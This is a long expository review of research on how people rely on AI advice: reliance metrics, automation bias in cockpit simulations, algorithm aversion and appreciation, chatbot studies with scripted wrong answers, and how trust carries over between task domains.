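| **Misleading answers resisted** | 100% | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| **AI errors in the final answers (out of 20)** | 6 | 15 | 20 | 6 |
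| **Final accuracy** | 70% | 81% | 80% | 94% |

The bottom two rows are hard to reconcile if over-reliance simply means giving the same wrong answer as the AI. By that definition, the person who ignores the AI over-relies on it six times, even though she made those mistakes without its help. In Raees and Papangelis's review, thirteen studies reported over-reliance as a separate measure and only eight reported under-reliance. Over-reliance can therefore look more common in a tally of published findings partly because more researchers looked for it.

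Schemmer's pair leaves out the six shared mistakes, but researchers can't simply average the two percentages. Someone who ignores the AI and someone who always follows it both average 50%, although their accuracies are 70% and 80%. Here the useful corrections matter more because there are more of them:

final accuracy = 56 + 24 × (share of corrections accepted) + 14 × (share of misleading answers resisted).

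Small samples are another difficulty. The participant's 36% is based on only 14 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%. In an experiment with 20 questions, she would see about three such cases, and fewer with a more accurate AI. Researchers therefore usually have to pool many people's answers to measure resistance to errors, which tells them little about any one person.

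### Why counting the errors people follow can mislead

Suppose a participant has no idea which disagreements the AI gets right. If she follows it in a share p of them, she can expect to be right on

56 + 24p + 14(1 − p) = 70 + 10p

questions out of 100. She does best by always following it, which gives her 80. Yet a researcher who counts the misleading answers she accepted will say that she over-relied 14 times. She could have avoided some of those errors only by rejecting answers at random, which would have cost her more correct answers than it saved.

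Counting each kind of error can even lead to the wrong advice. If she follows the AI in 29 of the 38 disagreements, chosen at random, she will on average accept about 11 wrong answers and reject about 6 right ones. She will be right only 77.6% of the time and would do better by following the AI more, even though most of her errors are what researchers call over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published work. In several experiments, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, yet most of their losses came from accepting wrong recommendations.

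### The wrong level or the wrong cases?

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, interprets it perfectly, and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. A person who follows the AI more often than this ideal decision-maker over-relies.

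To find out what that costs, they use four scores. R₀ is the score from always using the better of the two sources, and R is the ideal decision-maker's score. Rₘ is the best score that anyone could get at the person's own reliance level, and B is the score that she actually got. Then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀).

In the example, R₀ is 80, since the AI is the better source. Suppose the questions contain enough information to settle every disagreement, so R is 94. The participant followed the AI in 29 disagreements. Someone with perfect judgement who had to follow the AI 29 times would accept all 24 useful corrections and 5 misleading answers, which gives an Rₘ of 89. The participant scored 81. Of the 13 points she lost, 5 came from following the AI too often and 8 from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by the 14 points between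 R₀ and R gives a reliance loss of 0.36 and a discrimination loss of 0.57.

The result depends heavily on how much information the ideal decision-maker has. Suppose the only clue is the participant's confidence. She is confident in 10 of the disagreements and right in 8 of those, and she is right in 6 of the other 28. The ideal decision-maker would keep her 10 confident answers, follow the AI in the other 28 cases, and expect a score of 86. The participant followed the AI only one more time than that, which lost her 0.6 points. She lost the other 4.4 points by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. If there were no clues, the ideal decision-maker would always follow the AI, and nobody could over-rely on it.

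Real experiments rarely show how much an ideal decision-maker could have learned from each question. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound, which assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known the outcomes in the data, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together. Their main comparisons use the upper bound, which gives the ideal decision-maker some hindsight, but they report that the grouped analysis supports the same conclusions.

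Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not clearly improve performance, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading people to trust it less in general would have helped very little.

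In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so they had almost no chance of outperforming the AI alone. The third, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right level of reliance, though they were slightly worse at telling when to follow the AI and when to trust their own judgment. If that holds generally, asking for a prediction first, as the standard experiment does, changes the behaviour being measured, and people who see the advice straight away may rely on it less sensibly than the published figures suggest.

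The method covers only choices between a person's own first answer and the AI's. It doesn't cover a teacher who first thinks of giving 60, sees that the model gave 70, and settles on 68. Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work. A large discrimination loss also doesn't show whether the person misjudged the AI's chances of being right or their own.

### Accuracy depends on the overrides

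Schoeffer and colleagues reach similar conclusions without needing a first answer. On a yes-or-no question, overriding the AI turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. So

final accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides,

with each term as a percentage of all decisions. The participant in the example overrode the AI 9 times, and 5 of those overrides were right, which is why she scored 81 against its 80. To beat the AI, a person has to be right in more than half of her overrides.

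The number of overrides also limits her accuracy. With 9 overrides, it could have been anywhere from 71%, if all were wrong, to 89%, if all were right. Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance by where her actual accuracy, 81%, falls in that range, which here is (81 − 71)/(89 − 71), or 0.56. If she had followed the 80%-accurate AI in fewer than 60% of cases, she could not have beaten it however well she chose, because she would have overridden it more than 40 times and it made only 20 errors. More of her overrides would have been wrong than right.

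Two groups can reach the same accuracy while relying on an AI very differently. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and two kinds of explanation that both bring people to 60% accuracy. With one kind, people follow the AI in only 30% of cases, but it is right in all of them. With the other, they follow it in 90% of cases, and every override is a mistake. Judged by accuracy alone, the two explanations would look equally good.

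Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following an AI in a larger share of cases than it gets right. This definition fits the idea of calibrated reliance, but matching the AI's accuracy is poor advice for someone who can't tell when the AI is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the person in the first section who followed an 80%-accurate tool in a random 80% of cases would be right only 68% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI does better than chance, a person who can't spot its errors gains by following it more, but can't expect to do better than the AI alone.

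### What people say about their trust

Asking people how much they trust a system takes much less work than observing what they do with a hundred answers. But a trust rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy, so a researcher can't tell from the rating alone whether it is too high. The rating also describes an attitude to the whole system, while reliance can vary from one answer to the next.

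People's reported trust in an AI is only loosely related to how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and how far they followed an AI's recommendations, so differences in reported trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. After the researchers controlled for participants' initial opinions, trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted reliance, and its effect was modest. A questionnaire that combines competence with warmth or good intentions would probably predict behaviour less well than one that measures competence alone.

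Stated opinions can also be more accurate than behaviour. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. When participants received no feedback on their answers, their reliance did not track the quality of the advice at all, but their ratings still did to some extent. A survey alone would have suggested that these participants were suitably wary, while their choices alone would not have shown that they had noticed something was wrong.

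Interviews suggest some reasons for the gap. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) asked eight graduate students about electrical engineering explanations from people and from AI. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it because it was private and always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently, but eight people's descriptions of their own habits are limited evidence for this. The larger correlation above suggests the two are at least partly connected.

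Asking people whether they intend to rely on advice doesn't show whether they do, either. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, trust was the strongest correlate of people's intention to rely on the advice, though their views of its quality and safety had small independent associations. The study did not observe whether anyone acted on the advice, and it recommends checking stated intentions against behaviour where possible.

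### How realistic are the experiments?

Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI reliance in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They argue that this research largely overlooks the need to reproduce realistic decisions. They also conclude that people rely on AI better when they engage with its advice, but that such engagement is rare and has a drawback.

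Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In about 45% of the studies, the tasks had no connection with the participants' expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI instead of a real one. A simulation lets researchers decide exactly when the AI is wrong, which makes the measures easier to calculate, but participants may treat its errors differently from those of a system they know.

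Low stakes may matter even more. A crowd worker who would lose a few cents by accepting a wrong answer may be sensible not to spend two minutes checking it. A doctor has far more to lose and usually knows more about the subject, but she may also have less time. The crowd worker's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the doctor's, and it is hard to predict whether she would rely on the AI more or less.

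### When the advice is a conversation

The standard experiment has one question, one recommendation and one final decision. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with language models don't fit this pattern. A model may give arguments for two options without recommending either, and a user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion. Over several exchanges, the model can also influence which options the user considers, so no single message contains the advice she followed.

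The woman with the painkiller is difficult to score because she had no first answer, and neither of Schemmer's measures applies without one. An experimenter could make her guess before asking the AI, but that might make her think about the question in a way she wouldn't have at home. Schoeffer's measure would still apply if she had to choose between yes and no, but not if the AI's reply were three paragraphs on doses and symptoms and she acted on half of it.

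Researchers can recover some of the detail by measuring reliance at several points. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) split a complex task into steps and recorded whether people relied on the AI appropriately at each one. People who relied on it appropriately at the intermediate steps performed about equally well whichever version of the task they received. Their reported trust did not differ significantly between versions, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected differences in how people worked. For writing tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting how many of the model's words or suggestions a user keeps. Like the weight of advice, this measures influence, and it may miss ideas the user rephrases.

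More broadly, they propose judging reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted. Over-reliance then means relying on the model and not getting the desired result, and under-reliance means failing without the model when relying on it would have worked. These definitions can cover career advice or a letter to a landlord, where no answer is simply correct. But they have the problem Fok and Weld identified with grading reliance by outcome, because a user who follows excellent advice and has bad luck counts as over-relying. To identify under-reliance, a researcher would also have to know what would have happened if the user had relied on the model.

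Researchers can avoid artificial laboratory tasks by studying records of real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses such records to study how people question language models' answers, notes that they contain what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. For example, a patient who closes the window and calls a pharmacist leaves the same record as one who takes the tablet without checking further. To help address this gap, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) records people's behaviour during conversations and measures their over-reliance separately. It identifies five behaviour patterns associated with over-reliance. If those patterns also hold outside the experiment, researchers could look for them in ordinary use, though they would still need to know which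 of the model's answers were wrong.

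## Do people follow automated advice too much or too little?

Psychologists have found evidence that people follow automated advice both too much and too little. In the 1990s, researchers working with NASA found that people with a computer aid often followed its false instructions and missed events that it did not report. Later, a group at the Wharton School found that people abandoned a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even though it forecast better than they did. Experiments with language models have since found both patterns. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what participants could see and what they had to choose between.

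### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

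Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right.

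The aid missed six events. On average, students who had it failed to respond to 2.44 of the six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed its recommendation an average of 3.92 times (65%). Skitka calls the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23% made all six.

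Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this. It correctly reported 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but the students estimated both figures at about 82%. They expected mistakes, and the gauges that could have exposed them were on the same screen. As in the experiments described earlier, people's stated opinion of a system was a poor guide to how they used it.

Even so, the aid improved students' performance overall. Those who had it averaged 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, aided students averaged 83 correct responses and unaided students 72, which more than made up for the aided students' six or so extra mistakes on the 12 events where it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which fits the events where the aid failed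 but not the overall totals. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five.

Some of this reliance was therefore sensible. A student who read every gauge before obeying the aid would have saved little effort by having it, and the joystick task needed constant attention. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can suggest the wrong cause for such errors. A student may miss a gauge while the aid is silent without ever having decided to trust the silence, because having an alarm can change where people look. Alberdi and colleagues warn that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, don't address all the causes.

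Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

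In a study of pilots flying with electronic cockpit displays, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared, so they may not have realised how little evidence they had acted on. The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

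### Algorithm aversion after a visible error

A 2000 review that pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour found that statistical algorithms were about 10% more accurate on average than human forecasters. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked why people often prefer a human forecaster anyway. They ran five experiments with 2,367 participants in total, and the algorithm was more accurate than the humans in all five.

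In the first experiment, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They predicted past students' class percentiles from real application data, and a statistical model did the same. Before the main task, one group saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results. A second group made their own predictions and then saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

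People who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The same was true when participants predicted the ranking of US states, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They suggest that a driver whose own shortcut adds 20 minutes to her trip will probably dismiss the mistake, but may stop using a navigation system that makes the same one.

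It can be reasonable to lower one's opinion of a model after seeing it fail. Someone who expects a model to come within five percentiles nine times out of ten, and sees it do so only three times, should expect less of it. But a failure rate that high also suggests that students are hard to predict, so she should expect less of herself too. People who saw only the model's results had to infer this. Those who saw both sets of results could compare them directly, and many still chose the worse forecaster. This is under-reliance even by the strategy-graded standard, because they had the evidence to choose better.

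### Algorithm appreciation and the differences in design

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people moved their answers further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held for numerical estimates about something they could see, forecasts of songs' popularity, and predictions of romantic attraction.

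| | What participants knew of the errors | Their alternative to the automated advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skitka** | They could find errors by checking the gauges | Reading the instruments themselves | They obeyed many false instructions |
| **Dietvorst and colleagues** | Some groups saw the model's past errors | Their own or another participant's forecasts | Seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it |
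| **Logg and colleagues** | They had no record of past errors to judge by | Advice said to come from a person | They gave more weight to the algorithm |

These results are compatible because people can start with a favourable view of algorithms, act on it while the errors stay hidden, and lose it when they see the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expected that people might be willing to trust an algorithm they had no experience with.

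Reliance on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, perhaps because they thought more highly of their own judgement than of a stranger's. This can't fully explain algorithm aversion, since Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion when the human forecaster was someone else. The form of the choice probably added to the difference. Participants in the business-school experiment had to use one source for all ten students, so a slight preference for their own forecasts meant ignoring the model. If they could have moved partway towards its predictions, the same preference might have produced a weight of advice of 0.4.

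Expertise made people less willing to follow algorithms in some studies. The professional forecasters whom Logg and colleagues tested gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study with a similar result. But expertise doesn't always make people sceptical, since the pilots still acted on a false fire warning. Perhaps this is because the forecasters had to decide how much weight a new source deserved, while the pilots were responding to familiar equipment in an apparent emergency.

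People can also show algorithm appreciation without over-relying on the algorithm. In the earlier example with error spreads of 10 and 6 points, the best weight on the AI's estimate was 0.82. Someone who gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.5 and a person's advice 0.3 would show algorithm appreciation while relying on the algorithm too little.

### How people use a chatbot that is often wrong

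In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people use a language model on questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The data include 9,593 answers from 1,372 people, mostly in three main experiments. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, each with a short explanation.

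In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People with access answered 71.0% of questions correctly where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without access. These accuracy figures include questions on which people did not consult the chatbot, so the effect when they did was probably larger.

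The 79.8% agreement rate overstates the chatbot's influence, though, because the questions are designed to elicit the same wrong answer, and many people would have given it without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their average accuracy was about 51%, only five or six points higher than that of people working alone, so they became more overconfident. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

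Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their pooled experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, so a participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would be counted the same as one who copied the answer without reading it. People who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability followed wrong answers less often, as did people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. This fits the idea that scrutiny helps, but doesn't show how much scrutiny took place in any given case.

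### Was it reasonable to follow the chatbot?

One objection to calling this over-reliance is that the researchers made the chatbot give wrong answers about half the time without warning participants, most of whom would have had reason to expect ChatGPT to do much better. If someone expected it to be right nine times out of ten and knew she often fell for trick questions, it was sensible for her to accept its answer. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

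The objection holds to some extent even at the chatbot's actual accuracy. A person who copied all of its answers would have been right about 50% of the time, compared with 45.8% for people who worked alone. The chatbot lowered participants' accuracy on the questions it got wrong, but raised it by more on the questions it got right.

However, these questions are easy to check. In the bat-and-ball problem, a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat add up to $1.20, not the $1.10 stated in the problem. Participants could catch a mistake like this without knowing how reliable the chatbot was, but they needed a reason to check. By the rule for when a check is worth making, even a few seconds of arithmetic is not worth doing if nothing depends on the answer.

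In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. They were therefore better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, not just more suspicious of it. The researchers introduced payment and feedback together, so the results don't show which mattered more.

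Shaw and Nave argue that if people had followed the chatbot simply because they thought it was accurate, feedback should have corrected them. Yet the paid group accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants had little chance to learn, though, since each had seven questions, used the chatbot on only some of them, and might have seen it fail once or twice.

The result does show that the same chatbot can be worth following for one group and not for another. People who received neither payment nor feedback got 49.6% of questions right with access to the chatbot and 42.4% without. With payment and feedback, they got 63.3% right with access and 64.2% without. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so once people were trying harder, access to it did not improve their scores on average, but many of them continued to follow it.

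In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants with 30 seconds per question followed 67.4% of the right answers they saw and 72.3% of the wrong ones. Participants without a time limit followed 80.3% of the right answers and 74.6% of the wrong ones. Neither group was good at telling which answers to accept. The time-limited group followed wrong answers more often than right ones, but this may be chance, because Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how selective people were.

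### What happens when people learn the assistant's record

Jones and colleagues varied an assistant's record of accuracy much more widely in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it. In the first four discussions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth discussion tested the effect of that record.

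The third experiment, with 420 students, made this test difficult by ending with a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant argued for the wrong answer regardless of its record. The table shows the percentage of people who switched to the wrong answer after a conversation or after a one-line hint that stated the answer without an argument.

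| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, without feedback** | 38% | 48% |
| **One-line hint, with feedback** | 25% | 6% |
| **One-line hint, without feedback** | 19% | 16% |

With feedback after each discussion, people relied far more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded slightly more people than the helpful one, although that difference could easily be chance. The assistant's good record also did harm here, because the 67% were people who gave up a correct answer. Their mistake was partly understandable, because the feedback had just shown them that two of their own confident answers were wrong and that the assistant had been right every time.

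The conversations persuaded 42% of people overall, compared with 17% for the hints. The hints were labelled as coming from an AI assistant, so the label alone can't explain most of the assistant's influence. People may therefore find a bare AI score easier to resist than the same score with a fluent explanation, at least if they are already confident.

The 61% of people mentioned earlier who followed an unhelpful assistant's final advice were in the first experiment, where they felt unsure about the last question. Even so, they used the feedback poorly. When a question has two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because you can choose the opposite answer. Four cases can't prove that an adviser is always wrong, and the researchers had said only that the assistant might not always be correct, but the evidence hardly justified following its advice.

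In their first discussion, most people accepted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with them. Between the first and fourth discussions, acceptance rose from 80% to 95% in the group with the helpful assistant. It fell from 77% to 54% in a group whose assistant was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% in the group with the unhelpful assistant. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, reliance did not change systematically from one discussion to the next, and about nine in ten people accepted the assistant's answer at the end, regardless of how often it had been right.

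People had some ability to recognise a false argument, but it depended on what they already believed. Jones and colleagues pooled the cases in which the truth of the assistant's position was independent of its record. They estimated that a true position was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one when people had been 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point more persuasive when they had been 50% confident. The woman with the painkiller had no firm opinion about drug interactions, so she would probably have found a false answer about as convincing as a true one.

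### How language models compare with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, or another participant. Everyone received feedback. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of discussions, while human advisers did so in 65%. In first discussions where the adviser disagreed with the participant, before either kind of adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

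The human advisers were other online participants, not experts, and they had to defend an answer the researchers had chosen. Nearly half the time, they had rejected that answer themselves. The model's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics much more often. When arguing for true answers, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations and the model in about 5%. The comparison shows that GPT-5 argued better than untrained people, but not that people would prefer a chatbot's medical advice to a pharmacist's.

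The researchers described both the human and AI advisers only as "an advisor". Of those who talked to the model, 94% correctly identified it as an AI. People who talked to a human were about equally likely to guess human or AI, and their guess made little difference to how often they were persuaded. This differs from the experiments by Logg and colleagues, in which people gave more weight to advice because of where they thought it came from.

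The model's record affected people more than a human adviser's did. In the final discussion, 90% of participants accepted the answer of a model that had always been right, compared with 55% for a model that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. People who saw the model make mistakes became much less willing to follow it, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, while reliance on error-prone humans barely changed. But people followed the model so much more at the start that, even after its mistakes, at least as many accepted its answer as accepted a human's.

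### How the findings fit together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. The losses came mainly from tasks where the AI was better than the people. On those tasks, people must have done more harm than good by overriding the AI. Most of these experiments came before the widespread use of chatbots, and the averages don't show whether people would do better by following current systems more.

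The experiments with language models suggest that people at first rely heavily on the AI and are poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and that they rely on it much less after seeing errors. Whether relying on it less helps them depends on how good the system is. Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. When they disagree, she at first follows the AI in 93% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. After seeing some errors, she follows it in 60% and 47% of those cases, respectively. The table shows how often her final answers would be right with two systems.

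| | AI is right 80% of the time | AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **High initial reliance** | 81% | 56% |
| **Reliance after visible errors** | 78% | 63% |
| **No reliance** | 70% | 70% |

Suppose a person uses two AI systems, one more accurate than the other, and follows each one's advice much less often after seeing it make an error. She then accepts far fewer wrong answers from both. With the better system, she loses more by rejecting right answers than she gains by rejecting wrong ones. With the worse system, relying on it less helps her, but she should have stopped using it. A study of the better system could therefore report that people trust AI too little after an error, and a study of the worse one that they trust it too much, even though she behaved the same way with both.

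## Does reliance track an AI system's competence from one domain to another?

A general-purpose AI model answers questions on many subjects through the same text box, but its accuracy varies by subject. Someone who uses it for grammar, travel and medicine has to decide how much its performance on one subject should change what she expects on another. Carry-over is the effect that her belief about the model's accuracy in one subject has on her belief about its accuracy in another. Some carry-over is usually sensible, because a model that does unusually well on one subject may be better in general.

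### How much should carry over?

Suppose that AI systems on average answer 80% of grammar questions and 60% of drug questions correctly, and that accuracy varies equally from system to system on both subjects. Let r be the correlation between the two accuracies across systems. If a user comes to believe that her own tool is right 90% of the time on grammar, her best estimate for drugs is

expected accuracy on drugs = 60 + r × (90 − 80).

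A belief 10 points above the average on one subject should therefore raise her expectation on the other by 10r points. At a correlation of 0.6 she should expect 66%. Only if r is zero should she ignore the grammar results and start again from 60%. (If the spreads differ, the adjustment is multiplied by the ratio of the second to the first.)

The woman with the painkiller expected the drug answers to be as good as the grammar answers, which in this example would mean 90%. Her mistake has little to do with r, because even with a perfect correlation the right figure would be 70%, since drug questions are harder for all the systems. To get this right, she needs to know how AI systems generally do on drug questions, which she can't learn from using one for grammar.

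The formula applies to her estimate of the tool's accuracy, which should change by less than the raw results alone would suggest. Suppose she expects 80% accuracy on grammar and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, eight of them right. If she then sees ten correct answers in a row, her new estimate is 18 out of 20, or 90%. At a correlation of 0.6, that 10-point rise should raise the accuracy she expects on drug questions by 6 points. If she treated the ten answers as proof of 100% accuracy, she would raise it by 12 points.

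The value of r depends on which systems she has in mind. It is probably high across all language models released since 2020, because later models have improved on most subjects, but it could be much lower among the leading models of a single month. People seem to assume that r is high. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence that they were not. Participants never formed a full picture of the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

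### An experiment with three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) directly measured carry-over between tasks. Each of 240 American adults did three tasks in random order with the same simulated AI assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200 across all participants. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

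A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next, or about 4 points in a simpler version of the analysis. Some of this link could come from people who give high ratings to everything. Participants began a task expecting about 8 points more accuracy for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. The main analysis adjusted for such differences, but only roughly, because each person had only two usable starting beliefs. Biswas and colleagues found better evidence when they left earlier beliefs out of the analysis: the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted the next starting belief. Because the tasks came in random order, a habit of giving high ratings could not produce this result.

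Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of expectations between tasks as irrational, because they assume that a rational person would reset her expectations for each new task. That is right only if AI systems' accuracies on different tasks are uncorrelated. If real systems' accuracies on grammar and travel vary about equally, participants carried over roughly the right amount if the correlation is about 0.3, but too little if it is 0.7. The experiment can't be used to estimate the correlation for real systems, because the researchers scripted the accuracies.

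In the experiment, carrying expectations over from one task to another misled people. The assistant had one task at each level of accuracy, so its accuracy averaged 45% on the two tasks other than images and 75% on the two other than grammar. Participants didn't know about this design, but anyone who did would have lowered their expectations after a good result and raised them after a bad one. Outside a laboratory, a good result on one task is more likely to be a good sign for the next.

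Participants also learned slowly within each task. In the Bayesian calculation that the researchers used as a standard, each new answer moves the estimate by

(outcome − current estimate) / (n + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one, and n is how firmly the person held her initial belief, expressed as a number of answers. If she starts at 70% with an n of 9 and the first answer is wrong, she should move by −0.7/10, or 7 points down. Participants moved about half as far as this standard required. The researchers estimated n by asking people how a single right or wrong answer would change their minds, and errors in those estimates could make people look slower to learn than they were.

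Suppose someone begins the grammar task believing the assistant is right 70% of the time, gives that belief the weight of 10 observations, and then sees three right answers out of ten. A Bayesian estimate would fall to 50%. If she updates half as much, her estimate falls only to about 60%, although the assistant is right just 30% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin to decide whether a sentence is correct.

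Participants' beliefs did affect whether they handed the decision to the AI. With self-confidence held constant, a 10-point higher belief in the AI raised the odds of handing over the decision by about 21%. With belief in the AI held constant, 10-point higher self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%. Participants also let the AI answer less often on grammar, where it performed worst, than on travel and images.

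This last result suggests that reliance tracked competence, but the choice of task could also explain it. The AI was always 30% accurate on grammar, and people may prefer to judge English sentences themselves however accurate the AI is. Biswas and colleagues needed each participant to experience several levels of accuracy, but they could still have rotated those levels among the tasks, so that the AI was excellent at grammar for some people and poor at it for others.

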